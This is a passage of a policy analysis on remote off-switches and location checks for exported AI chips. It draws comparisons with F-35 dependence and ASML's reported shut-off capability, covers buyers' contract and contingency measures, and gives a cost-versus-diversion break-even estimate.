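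That reluctance continued after June. In September, IO+'s *EU wants to exclude U.S. tech. Defense warns of risks* (2026) reported that Europe's defence sector was worried about plans to use American companies less for sensitive digital work. Italy signed a joint statement on AI at the Pax Silica summit, a move that Decode39, an Italian news site, described as a step closer to Washington's technology strategy.

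Some buyers may switch AI models, which is cheaper than switching chips. Reiners thought Europeans might find Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, hard to resist. They are much cheaper to run than American models and, in his view, perform about as well. A buyer could run one on American chips, so switching from American models would not necessarily reduce Nvidia's sales.

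### F-35 buyers and a switch nobody has found

The F-35, a stealth fighter made by the American company Lockheed Martin, provides a longer record of how allies behave. In March 2025, after the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, newspapers across Europe asked whether it could disable the jets remotely.

Belgium's defence chief said he had no indication that the F-35 could be disabled remotely, and the Swiss defence ministry flatly denied it. The Pentagon office that runs the programme said "there is no kill switch", in a statement that Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours* reproduces. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* found no evidence of one.

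TWZ, a defence news site, argued that the United States wouldn't need a switch because most foreign F-35s depend on it in other ways:

- **Parts and repairs.** Operators must send many sealed electronic units back to approved facilities, because nobody in their own country knows how to repair them.
- **The logistics network.** A cloud-based system manages maintenance and loads mission data onto the aircraft.
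- **Mission data.** Files on enemy air defences, which help the jet avoid detection, depend on work at American facilities under American policy. Britain asked for its own laboratory to reprogram them, and the United States refused in 2009.

An expert quoted in Fortune (2025) said that an F-35, or even a whole fleet, could become inoperable if updates stopped. AI chips would hold up much better, since most of a fleet would still work after three years without replacements. Buyers of AI chips would therefore otherwise depend less on their supplier than F-35 buyers do, but an off-switch would give the chip supplier a power over its customers that the F-35's supplier apparently lacks.

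Israel negotiated terms that remove much of this dependence. It can fly its F-35s without the logistics network, install its own software and do major maintenance itself, though it still needs parts from abroad. TWZ described Israel as the only operator with such a deal.

The table shows what six countries have done about their orders.

| Country | Earlier plan | Position in 2026 | Reported reasons |
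|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 27 jets | 16 more on order | Went ahead despite American threats over Greenland |
| Switzerland | 36 | About 30 | Rising cost |
| Spain | Considered up to 50 | None | Preference for European jets |
| Canada | 88 | Officially still 88, but under review | Trade dispute and industrial policy |
| Portugal | No decision | Still undecided | Weighing cost, capability and strategy |
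| Germany | An existing order | May order more | Failure of a joint European fighter project |

Denmark had the best reason to worry. Its Ministry of Defence announced that it would add 16 F-35s to its original 27, and Aviation Week's *Denmark Finalizes 2nd F-35 Order Despite Production Fire, Trump Threats* reported that Denmark completed the deal despite its dispute with the United States over Greenland.

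Switzerland reduced its F-35A order because of cost, not the kill-switch rumours. Larson (2026) reported in *Switzerland Is Cutting Back on Its Lockheed Martin F-35A Joint Strike Fighter* that keeping all 36 jets would cost 1.1 billion francs more than the 6.035 billion budgeted. A parliamentary committee found that Switzerland had never had a fixed price, although its officials had believed it did.

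Spain turned down the F-35. Its defence ministry preferred the existing Eurofighter and, later, the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a joint European project, according to Breaking Defense's *Spain rules out F-35 order, prioritizes Eurofighter and FCAS*. Army Recognition reported that Spain's most senior officer had said in July 2025 that the country had no alternative with comparable stealth. By June 2026, FCAS had collapsed and Germany was considering more F-35s, according to Sprenger's *After FCAS demise, Germany's options include ordering more F-35 warplanes* (2026). A buyer that rejects a foreign product in favour of one that doesn't exist yet may end up with neither.

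Canada comes closest to splitting its order. Defence Industry Europe's *Canada weighs buying about 60 Saab Gripen fighters* reported that it was considering about 60 of the Swedish jets and a reduced fleet of 30 F-35s, with a decision expected after the American elections of November 2026. But in February its prime minister had confirmed early payments on 14 more F-35s, bringing its commitment to 30 (19FortyFive, 2026). Gilmour (2026) attributed the long review to politics and industrial policy. In May the Government of Canada (2026) chose Sweden's Saab as the preferred supplier of radar aircraft, but its announcement stressed what the aircraft would do and how they would contribute to North American defence.

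In October, Portugal had still not chosen a replacement for its older F-16s, according to *U.S. Makes F-35 Push As Portugal Weighs F-16 Replacement* (Newdick, 2026). These decisions suggest that fear of dependence can help a rival supplier when a buyer already has other reasons to choose that supplier. None of the six countries publicly gave a kill switch as its reason for cutting an order.

In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme, mainly because Turkey had bought Russian air-defence missiles. Turkey couldn't collect aircraft and parts it had already paid for. A chip buyer faces the same risk between payment and delivery, whether or not the chips have an off-switch.

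A more recent case may have involved an actual remote restriction. *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (Marinero, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, reports that in October Ukrainian forces found their Starshield satellite terminals limited to speeds of about 160 kilometres an hour, which disrupted fast drones. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX developed the system, said the US military and ultimately the president decided on such limits. Accounts differ on who imposed this one. If the reports are right, someone outside Ukraine restricted equipment its forces were using in a war, without touching the drones themselves.

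### ASML's remote shut-off

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest features on advanced chips and cost more than €200 million each. In May 2024 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could disable the machines at TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, if China invaded.

According to those sources, ASML could remotely force a shutdown as part of the machines' regular servicing and updates. They added that the machines soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. The companies and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. TNW (2024) noted that ASML describes its software as controlling all its lithography systems and speculated that the code might contain a kill switch. That is weaker evidence than the anonymous accounts, because software that controls a machine doesn't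 necessarily allow remote access.

The reports don't mention any cancelled orders. TSMC had no other supplier, so continued purchases would be weak evidence that it didn't mind the shut-off. It may also have welcomed it. Its chairman told CNN in 2023 that an invasion would make its factories unusable. The shut-off was meant to keep the machines from an invader, so TSMC and the holder of the switch wanted the same thing, much like the owner of a stolen phone and the company that can lock it.

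Europe has some leverage if its buyers of AI chips fear that Washington might use a kill switch against them. American chip designers rely on TSMC, which relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. France let the European Union join Pax Silica only after obtaining informal guarantees that Europe wouldn't have to copy American export controls on products such as these machines. European governments could ask for similar guarantees about the chips they buy.

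### Conditions in the Gulf and Malaysia

Gulf buyers have mostly accepted American conditions in return for chips. In 2024 The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* warned that too much protection could push Gulf countries towards America's adversaries. Since then they have largely moved closer to the United States. G42 of the United Arab Emirates had said in late 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware to protect its access to American technology. Two years later it and Humain of Saudi Arabia received their Blackwell approvals, with security and reporting requirements attached.

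Each approval covers up to 35,000 chips, worth about $1 billion at an assumed $30,000 each, so these are far more serious commitments than survey answers. But they show only that the buyers will accept reporting and security rules. Neither company has had to decide whether it would pay the same price for chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed.

Malaysia has tried to keep both American and Chinese suppliers. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of them, but her office withdrew the remarks the next day. That July Malaysia began requiring permits to export or tranship American AI chips, which helped Washington's campaign against smuggling.

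A small or medium-sized buyer may therefore struggle to add a Chinese supplier as insurance, because the American government may respond by restricting the buyer's access to American chips. Malaysian cloud companies must now run Nvidia's monitoring software, and data centres there need American licences for advanced chips. Malaysian buyers can accept these conditions, negotiate them or buy fewer chips, but they are unlikely to find equally good American chips without them.

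### Finding out who could stop the chips

Before negotiating, a buyer should list everything outside its control that the chips need. The delays in this table are approximate because they depend on the contract and how the buyer runs its machines.

| Dependency | Who controls it | What happens without it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licence, if the chip needs one | The issuer | The chip slows or stops | Days to weeks |
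| Hosted AI model | The model's developer | The service stops | Within hours |
| Rented chips | The cloud provider | The customer loses the machines | Within hours |
| Paid software | The software seller | Some programs may stop | When the licence lapses |
| Firmware and drivers | The chipmaker | Security holes stay open | Months |
| Repairs and replacements | The chipmaker and server maker | The fleet shrinks | Years |

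The list should include services that the buyer's suppliers depend on. A hospital might own its servers but still log in to them through an American company's cloud account. Even a careful list will miss some connections, and it can't reveal a hidden function in the chip.

For each item, the buyer should ask who is technically able to stop it and which governments could order them to. An American chipmaker's subsidiary in Dublin may sign the contract under Irish law, but its parent must still obey American export controls. The buyer should also ask the seller what it could do to chips already in the buyer's building if it received a letter like Anthropic's. If the seller answers "nothing", the contract should state this and name the engineer or auditor who checked.

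The US government's ability to disable the chips can change if Congress passes a new law or the seller signs new firmware. The contract can require the seller to report such changes, but a secret government order might forbid the seller from reporting them.

### Firmware inspection and contract terms

A contract can give the buyer the right to have the firmware independently inspected and to refuse any update that could stop or slow the chip. The buyer should keep its own copy of each approved firmware version so it can restore a machine without downloading anything from the seller. Refusing updates leaves known security flaws unpatched, and inspecting firmware can't find a switch hidden in the circuits.

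**Notice** is hard to guarantee by contract. The contract might require 30 days' warning before anyone withholds a licence, but the seller can't pass on a warning it doesn't receive, and Anthropic itself had only hours. A reserve stored on the chip is safer. If every chip always has at least 30 days of licence left, the buyer gets a month's warning even if the seller gets none. The issuer may resist because a smuggler would get the extra month too.

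Rights of appeal raise a similar problem, because a chipmaker can agree to arbitration but an arbitrator can't order a government to grant a licence. The buyer should therefore ask for an agreement with the issuer that requires written reasons, sets a deadline for a decision and keeps the chips running until then. Governments will probably want an exception for emergencies, which is the case the buyer most fears. Even so, reasons and deadlines would help a lawful data centre that the issuer had mistaken for a smuggler.

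Many contracts excuse a seller from paying compensation when a government order prevents it from delivering. The buyer should ask for an exception that requires a refund for lost use even when the seller did nothing wrong.

Suppose a company buys 10,000 chips for $300 million and expects to use them for five years. That averages about $164,000 a day, so an 18-day stop like the one in June would waste about $3 million, and lost customers could cost far more. The buyer could place 10% of the price, or $30 million, with a bank outside the United States and release it to the seller over the five years. At the start, this would cover six months of idle chips. It would not restart them, however, and sanctions could still make the money difficult to collect. The seller would probably also charge more for taking the risk.

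Switzerland's purchase of the F-35 shows that it matters whom a buyer contracts with. Switzerland bought the jets through the US government, and its procurement chief, Urs Loher, now wants to buy some equipment directly from American manufacturers. He called this one of the most important lessons of the purchase, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *F-35 tedarik sorunu yaşayan İsviçre, ABD'li üreticilerle doğrudan savunma sözleşmeleri imzalamayı hedefliyor*. A direct contract could make it clearer what each side has agreed to and whom to sue. But Loher acknowledged that American officials would have to approve such purchases, and they could still block an export.

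The terms a buyer gets also depend on its bargaining power. Israel obtained unusual freedom to maintain and modify its F-35s, while Britain couldn't get a laboratory for mission data. A university buying 200 chips won't get the terms that a national cloud provider might. Small buyers could negotiate together, or ask their government to publish standard terms that every public tender must include.

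### Running the chips without the supplier

A buyer can test its independence on part of the first delivery before paying for the rest. The test should copy what would happen if the supplier withdrew completely:

1. Block all traffic between the test cluster and the supplier, and suspend the supplier's staff accounts.
2. Turn the machines off and restart them from cold.
3. Wipe one server and rebuild it from locally stored firmware and software.
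4. Replace a failed chip from the buyer's own stock.
5. Run normal work for at least two months and record everything that stops or asks for a connection.

A two-month offline test is long enough to expose a monthly licence or a login that needs regular renewal. Like any offline test, it can miss a counter that takes longer to run out, or a stop command. It also can't show how quickly the buyer would fall behind without new software or better chips.

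Spare chips are a separate expense. If 5% of a fleet of 10,000 chips fails each year, the buyer needs about 500 replacements a year, or 1,500 over three years. At $30,000 each, a three-year stock would cost $45 million, 15% of the original purchase. Some spares may never be used, and all of them will lose value as newer chips appear. A buyer that could tolerate a smaller fleet might hold one year's supply and let the fleet shrink after that.

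### Keeping a second source

A second supplier protects against technical faults and delays as well as political risk. Spain's air force chief opposed relying on a single type of fighter because one structural fault could ground the whole fleet, according to Army Recognition. In March 2026, Switzerland looked for a European alternative to American Patriot air defences because of production delays (Ruitenberg, 2026, *Patriot production delays prompt Switzerland to seek European air-defense fallback*).

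AI chips from a second supplier need to run real work before an emergency. Software written for Nvidia's chips may need substantial changes to run well on another company's, and a cluster that nobody uses will probably fail when the buyer needs it. Suppose a government's essential services need 15% of its computing power. It could buy 20% of its capacity from a second supplier, which would leave some room for faults, and run those services there every day. Staff would have to maintain two systems, and splitting the orders might reduce the government's discounts.

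The risks a buyer is protected against depend on which supplier it chooses. Chips from AMD would help if Nvidia had a technical fault or a supply problem, but both companies must obey the same American export orders. Chinese chips would avoid that risk, but they would make the buyer depend on another foreign government and might cause trouble with BIS, the American export control agency. A European design might fall under friendlier law but still rely on TSMC, since Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips.

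Buyers who mainly use AI models, rather than train them, can take a cheaper precaution by storing an open-weight model on their own machines and regularly testing it on essential tasks. It may perform worse than the newest American model, but its developer can't withdraw a copy the buyer already has. If the chips themselves stop working, the buyer will need other machines to run the copy.

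## Estimating lost sales against prevented diversion

No chipmaker is known to have exported an AI chip with an off-switch, so the cost in lost sales has to be estimated without sales data. The estimate will be rough, but it can show which unknowns matter. Building and running the switch would probably cost much less than losing even a few per cent of foreign orders. The case for the switch also depends heavily on how much smuggling a location check would prevent without it.

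### Who pays for an off-switch

| Cost | Who pays first | What estimates exist |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | The chipmaker | Under $1 million for location-check firmware; for off-switches, estimates of time only |
| Running the licence service | The issuer | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers behind location checks |
| Support and compliance | Chipmakers, exporters and data centres | CSIS lists the tasks but doesn't price them |
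| Wrongful stops | The buyer, unless the contract says otherwise | Depends on the contract and the length of the stop |
| Price discounts | The chipmaker | CSIS gives no figure |
| Lost orders | The chipmaker and its suppliers | Indirect evidence only, such as the H20's collapse in China |

CSIS estimates that designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million, and more than $700 million for the newest manufacturing processes. An off-switch planned from the start would add only part of that amount. Adding one late could be worse, because major design changes usually take two to three years and a chipmaker can't accept that long a delay to its next product.

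Secure manufacturing costs money too. In 2020 the chipmaker Infineon studied embedding location tracking in chips, which would have meant programming and testing them in isolated, secure rooms. Erik Wood, a security director there, told Semiconductor Engineering that this would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one, and Infineon decided against it. An AI chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so even a much larger added cost would hardly affect its price.

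A licence service would cost more to run than location checks because lawful chips would eventually stop working if the service failed. It would need backup sites, staff on call at all hours and an office to hear appeals. The Congressional Budget Office assumed a cost of $240,000 per person for BIS staff. At that rate, 200 people would cost $48 million a year, excluding equipment.

Exporters and data centres would have their own work, which CSIS says includes audits, incident planning, and coordination between legal, engineering and sales teams. Tech Policy Press objected that under the Chip Security Act, law-abiding American companies would spend time and money reporting false alarms while experienced smugglers carried on much as before.

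Wrongful stops would be rare if the system worked well, but a single large one could be expensive. Suppose foreign customers buy $50 billion of chips a year, and $50 billion worth of their chips wear out each year. If all their chips stopped, the owners would waste about $137 million of hardware a day, before counting any lost business. They would bear that loss unless their contracts entitled them to compensation.

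A chipmaker can lose more profit by cutting prices than by losing customers. If it loses 2% of $50 billion in orders, it gives up $1 billion in revenue but avoids the cost of making those chips, so at a 50% profit margin its profit falls by $500 million. If it keeps every customer by cutting prices 2%, it still has to make all the chips, so its profit falls by the full $1 billion.

### The dispute over competitiveness

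Trade groups argue that mandatory controls would send customers to foreign suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association said rushing to legislate "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine global trust in American chips. The Information Technology Industry Council warned that tracking requirements could make American companies less competitive.

According to CSIS, chipmakers' main worry is that foreign buyers will come to see their products as instruments of American regulation, which would matter more than the engineering costs. Suppliers in Europe and Israel could then win orders by seeming politically neutral, even with less capable chips. UCLA professor John Villasenor told the American radio programme Marketplace (2025) that many potential buyers would "rightly" be uncomfortable with the surveillance that tracking involves.

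CSIS also cites allies' doubts about the F-35, but those had other causes. The trade groups were discussing location checks, but their argument is stronger against a kill switch, because a customer who dislikes being tracked has more reason to dislike a chip that someone else can shut down.

Supporters of location checks say the checks would increase exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that if officials can't see where chips go, they must either block sales to whole regions or accept smuggling. Blocking sales pushes customers towards other suppliers, so a check that lets officials approve more sales could help American companies keep them. The Fund adds that chipmakers may resist the checks because they profit from every chip they sell, including those that end up in China.

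Trade groups compare a chip that has a remote control with the same chip without it, while supporters of the control compare it with no chip at all. Either comparison could be right, depending on the country. A German company that can already import chips freely gains nothing from a new control and may resent it. A Malaysian company that now needs an American licence might accept the control if it made approval more likely.

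Chipmakers would also lose more sales from a voluntary switch than from a compulsory one, at least at first. If Nvidia alone added a switch, its customers could avoid it by buying from AMD, whereas if every American chipmaker had to add one, customers would have to buy from a foreign supplier to avoid it.

Some people think lost sales harm security as well as profits. Huang told the Senate that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. On that view, a customer who moves to Huawei harms American influence even if Nvidia quickly sells the chip to someone else, and an estimate based only on profit leaves out that harm.

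### What the June 2026 letter adds

In June 2026 six companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Chip Security Act. They argued that stronger checks would assure chipmakers and customers that they were obeying the law, which would lead to "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets. The signatories, which included GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, would probably benefit from the new requirements, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

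GeoComply has a commercial interest in the Act because it sells location checks to companies such as FanDuel and the BBC, which use them to restrict their services to approved places. Four months before the letter, GeoComply and the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, published a white paper urging Congress to pass the Act. The paper described location verification as the technique exporters would probably use most.

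The companies could be right despite their financial interest, and GeoComply's business gives their argument some support. A betting company that can prove where its customers are can operate where betting is legal without serving places where it isn't. Chip exporters might benefit similarly from proving where their chips are.

But the companies have little to lose if the June letter's prediction is wrong. They could sell location checks to chipmakers whether or not chip exports grew, while the chipmakers would bear any lost orders. A written promise from a foreign cloud company to buy more chips once the chips had location checks would be stronger evidence, as would a commitment from BIS to approve such sales within a fixed time. The letter also supports location checks, so even if its prediction is right, it doesn't show that an off-switch would increase sales.

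### How conditional licences could increase sales

The higher sales that supporters hope for depend on the government relaxing its rules for safer chips. It could do this through conditional export licences, which give a seller better access to foreign markets if its chips have specified security features. Tao Burga, a fellow at the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, sets out a detailed version in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*.

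Burga based the plan on an exemption in the rules of January 2025. It let a company in a partly restricted country receive up to 1,700 H100s, or the equivalent, each year without a licence. At Burga's valuation of $42.5 million, that is $25,000 per chip. Burga feared that smugglers would use cheap shell companies to exploit the exemption, and proposed the following changes:

1. BIS would lower the annual limit to 200 chips per company in countries with a higher risk of diversion, including Malaysia, Singapore and India.
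2. A chipmaker could apply for a "High Security" certificate for a chip model. It would have to prove that the security features worked, with the Defense Department and NIST helping BIS to assess the evidence.
3. Companies in those countries could still receive up to 1,700 certified chips a year.
4. The chipmaker would have to tell BIS immediately if it learned that someone was getting round the security features. BIS could then withdraw the certificate.

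A Malaysian company could therefore buy $42.5 million of certified chips a year without a licence, compared with $5 million of ordinary ones. If 27 such companies each bought the extra $37.5 million, they would make up for $1 billion of lost sales elsewhere.

That is a gain only relative to the new, lower limit. The old rules already allowed 1,700 chips of any kind, so a chipmaker that earned the certificate would only have kept the access it had. Burga acknowledged that the plan tightened controls on less secure chips without relaxing any, but noted that a government could design a more generous version. Sales would grow only if certified chips could be sold in places or quantities that the rules had barred.

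Tech Policy Press noted in May 2025 that the rule behind the exemption was no longer in effect. BIS could still apply the same idea to the licences it now requires for countries such as Malaysia, for example by deciding applications for certified chips within 30 days. It would need enough staff to meet that deadline.

Burga's plan also doesn't specifically reward disablement. Starting 60 days after the rule is published, a chip could earn the certificate with location checks. After ten months, a chip that slowed down sharply in a forbidden place could also qualify, but location checks alone would still be enough. A chipmaker would have no commercial reason to add an off-switch, which costs more and worries customers, unless adding one gave access to an even higher limit.

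Burga told Semiconductor Engineering that location checks would let the United States ship more chips to "semi-trusted" countries, but warned that remote shutdown could create new security vulnerabilities. Burga also opposed making every security feature compulsory, because some still need years of research and could make American chips slower or too expensive.

Burga cited as a precedent a 2016 rule that exempted sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. Every major American cloud company now offers and advertises storage that meets the standard. This shows companies will build a security feature in return for easier exports. But customers wanted encryption anyway because it protects their own data, whereas a kill switch mainly protects the exporting country from its customers.

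### A break-even example

The example below weighs a year of an off-switch's costs against the diversions it prevents. All the inputs are assumptions.

| Input | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign sales of AI chips | $50 billion a year | Round figure, possibly much too low |
| Profit margin on those sales | 50% | Round figure |
| Cost of running the switch | $100 million a year | Round figure |
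| Diversions prevented | 70,000 chips a year | Half of CNAS's median estimate for 2024 |
| Price of a chip | $25,000 | Burga's valuation |

If foreign sales fall by 2%, chipmakers lose $1 billion in revenue and $500 million in profit. The lost profit and running costs total $600 million, or about $8,600 for each diversion prevented. If sales fall by 20%, the total is $5.1 billion, or about $73,000 per diversion.

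If preventing one diversion is worth $25,000, preventing 70,000 is worth $1.75 billion. Subtracting the $100 million in running costs leaves $1.65 billion to offset lost profit, which is 6.6% of the $25 billion that chipmakers earn on foreign sales. By this measure, the switch is worth having if it drives away less than 6.6% of those sales.

A chip's price is a convenient but poor measure of the benefit of keeping it out of China. Buyers there have paid roughly 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, so a smuggled chip is worth at least $37,500 to $50,000 to them. The harm to American security could be greater than that if the chip trains a military system, or close to zero if it runs a shopping website. An official who thinks each diversion does $100,000 of harm could justify a kill switch even if sales fell by 20%.

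The assumption that the switch would prevent 70,000 diversions a year is optimistic. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI) compares the two countries' records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the smuggled servers cost $300,000 each and held eight chips, $3 billion would pay for about 80,000 chips, or 40,000 a year. To prevent 70,000 diversions a year, the switch would have to stop about 1.75 times as many chips as that route carried.

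The estimate of foreign sales is also uncertain. Nvidia's revenue, including domestic sales, was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026. If foreign sales of AI chips were $150 billion a year and smuggling did not grow with them, a 2% loss of sales would cost about $23,000 per prevented diversion instead of $8,600.

### Counting only what disablement adds

The example overstates the switch's value by attributing every prevented diversion to it. A government could instead use location checks alone, which are cheaper and less alarming to buyers. Stanciuc reported that Nvidia already requires these checks of neoclouds outside the United States. A fair comparison would include only the extra diversions that disablement prevents and the extra costs it causes.

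Suppose location checks would have prevented 50,000 of the 70,000 diversions by helping investigators and making smuggling riskier. The off-switch would then prevent only 20,000 more. If it costs an extra 2% of sales and the same $100 million to run, preventing each of those diversions costs $30,000, more than the price of a chip. Subtracting the cost of location-check servers would barely change the result.

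| Extra diversions prevented each year | Cost of each at 2% extra lost sales | At 5% | At 20% | Extra lost sales at which the cost is $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | $8,600 | $19,300 | $73,000 | 6.6% |
| 40,000 | $15,000 | $34,000 | $128,000 | 3.6% |
| 20,000 | $30,000 | $68,000 | $255,000 | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | $60,000 | $135,000 | $510,000 | 0.6% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. CSET has studied part of this question for location checks, and its researcher Jacob Feldgoise said in an interview that his team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios (Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). Timed pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. But detecting a diverted chip doesn't bring it back, and Feldgoise thought it was impossible to know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

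The case for adding a switch is stronger when location checks do less to stop smuggling. If checks lead to quick arrests and smugglers give up, there will be few smuggled chips left to disable. But if BIS receives thousands of leads that it can't follow up, many chips will still reach China, and a switch that survived tampering could disable them. Hiring more investigators might solve the same problem without upsetting buyers. A budget of $100 million a year would pay for more than 400 investigators at $240,000 each.

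Chipmakers also earn money from chips that smugglers buy, so those lost sales should be counted separately. If the switch prevents 20,000 diversions and nobody else buys those chips, chipmakers lose $500 million in revenue, or 1% of foreign sales. If foreign sales fell by 2%, half of that fall would be the intended result of the policy. Counting only the 1% lost from lawful customers lowers the cost per extra diversion prevented from $30,000 to $17,500. A chipmaker's accounts wouldn't separate the two kinds of loss, so officials should be wary of a company that blames an entire fall in sales on customers frightened by the switch.

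### Scarce supply and buyers who leave later

A lost order costs a chipmaker little if another customer is waiting for the same chip. Suppose 80% of the chips that foreign buyers reject go to other customers at full price. With 20,000 extra diversions prevented, the cost per extra diversion prevented would fall from $30,000 to $10,000 if buyers rejected 2% of the chips, and from $255,000 to $55,000 if they rejected 20%.

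Rejected chips are harder to resell if they were built for a particular market or approved only for certain buyers, as Nvidia's excess stock of H20s showed. Chips may also stop being scarce if factories expand or demand for AI slows, and the chipmaker would then bear the full loss from rejected sales.

Weak substitutes would also limit early losses. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that China can't yet make enough chips to meet world demand, and changing suppliers means rewriting software. A buyer that dislikes the kill switch may therefore keep buying American chips for several years while it prepares to leave. Tang and Tran found that access to the H200 didn't appear to change China's drive to use its own technology, so some Chinese buyers may leave even if the chips have no kill switch. Those lost sales shouldn't be counted as a cost of the switch.

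Burga warned that broad export restrictions encourage foreign companies to design American parts out of their products. An off-switch could have the same effect, which might not show up in the first year's sales. Suppose it costs chipmakers 2% of foreign sales in the first year, 4% in the second, and so on up to 10% in the fifth. Over five years they lose $7.5 billion in profit, and the switch costs another $500 million to run. If it prevents 20,000 extra diversions each year, the cost per prevented diversion averages $80,000, rising from $30,000 in the first year to $130,000 in the fifth.

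Sales figures from a one-year trial of the switch would therefore show mostly the early, smaller losses. A government would learn more by asking large customers what they plan to buy in three to five years, and by watching whether they move software to other companies' chips or help fund new ones.
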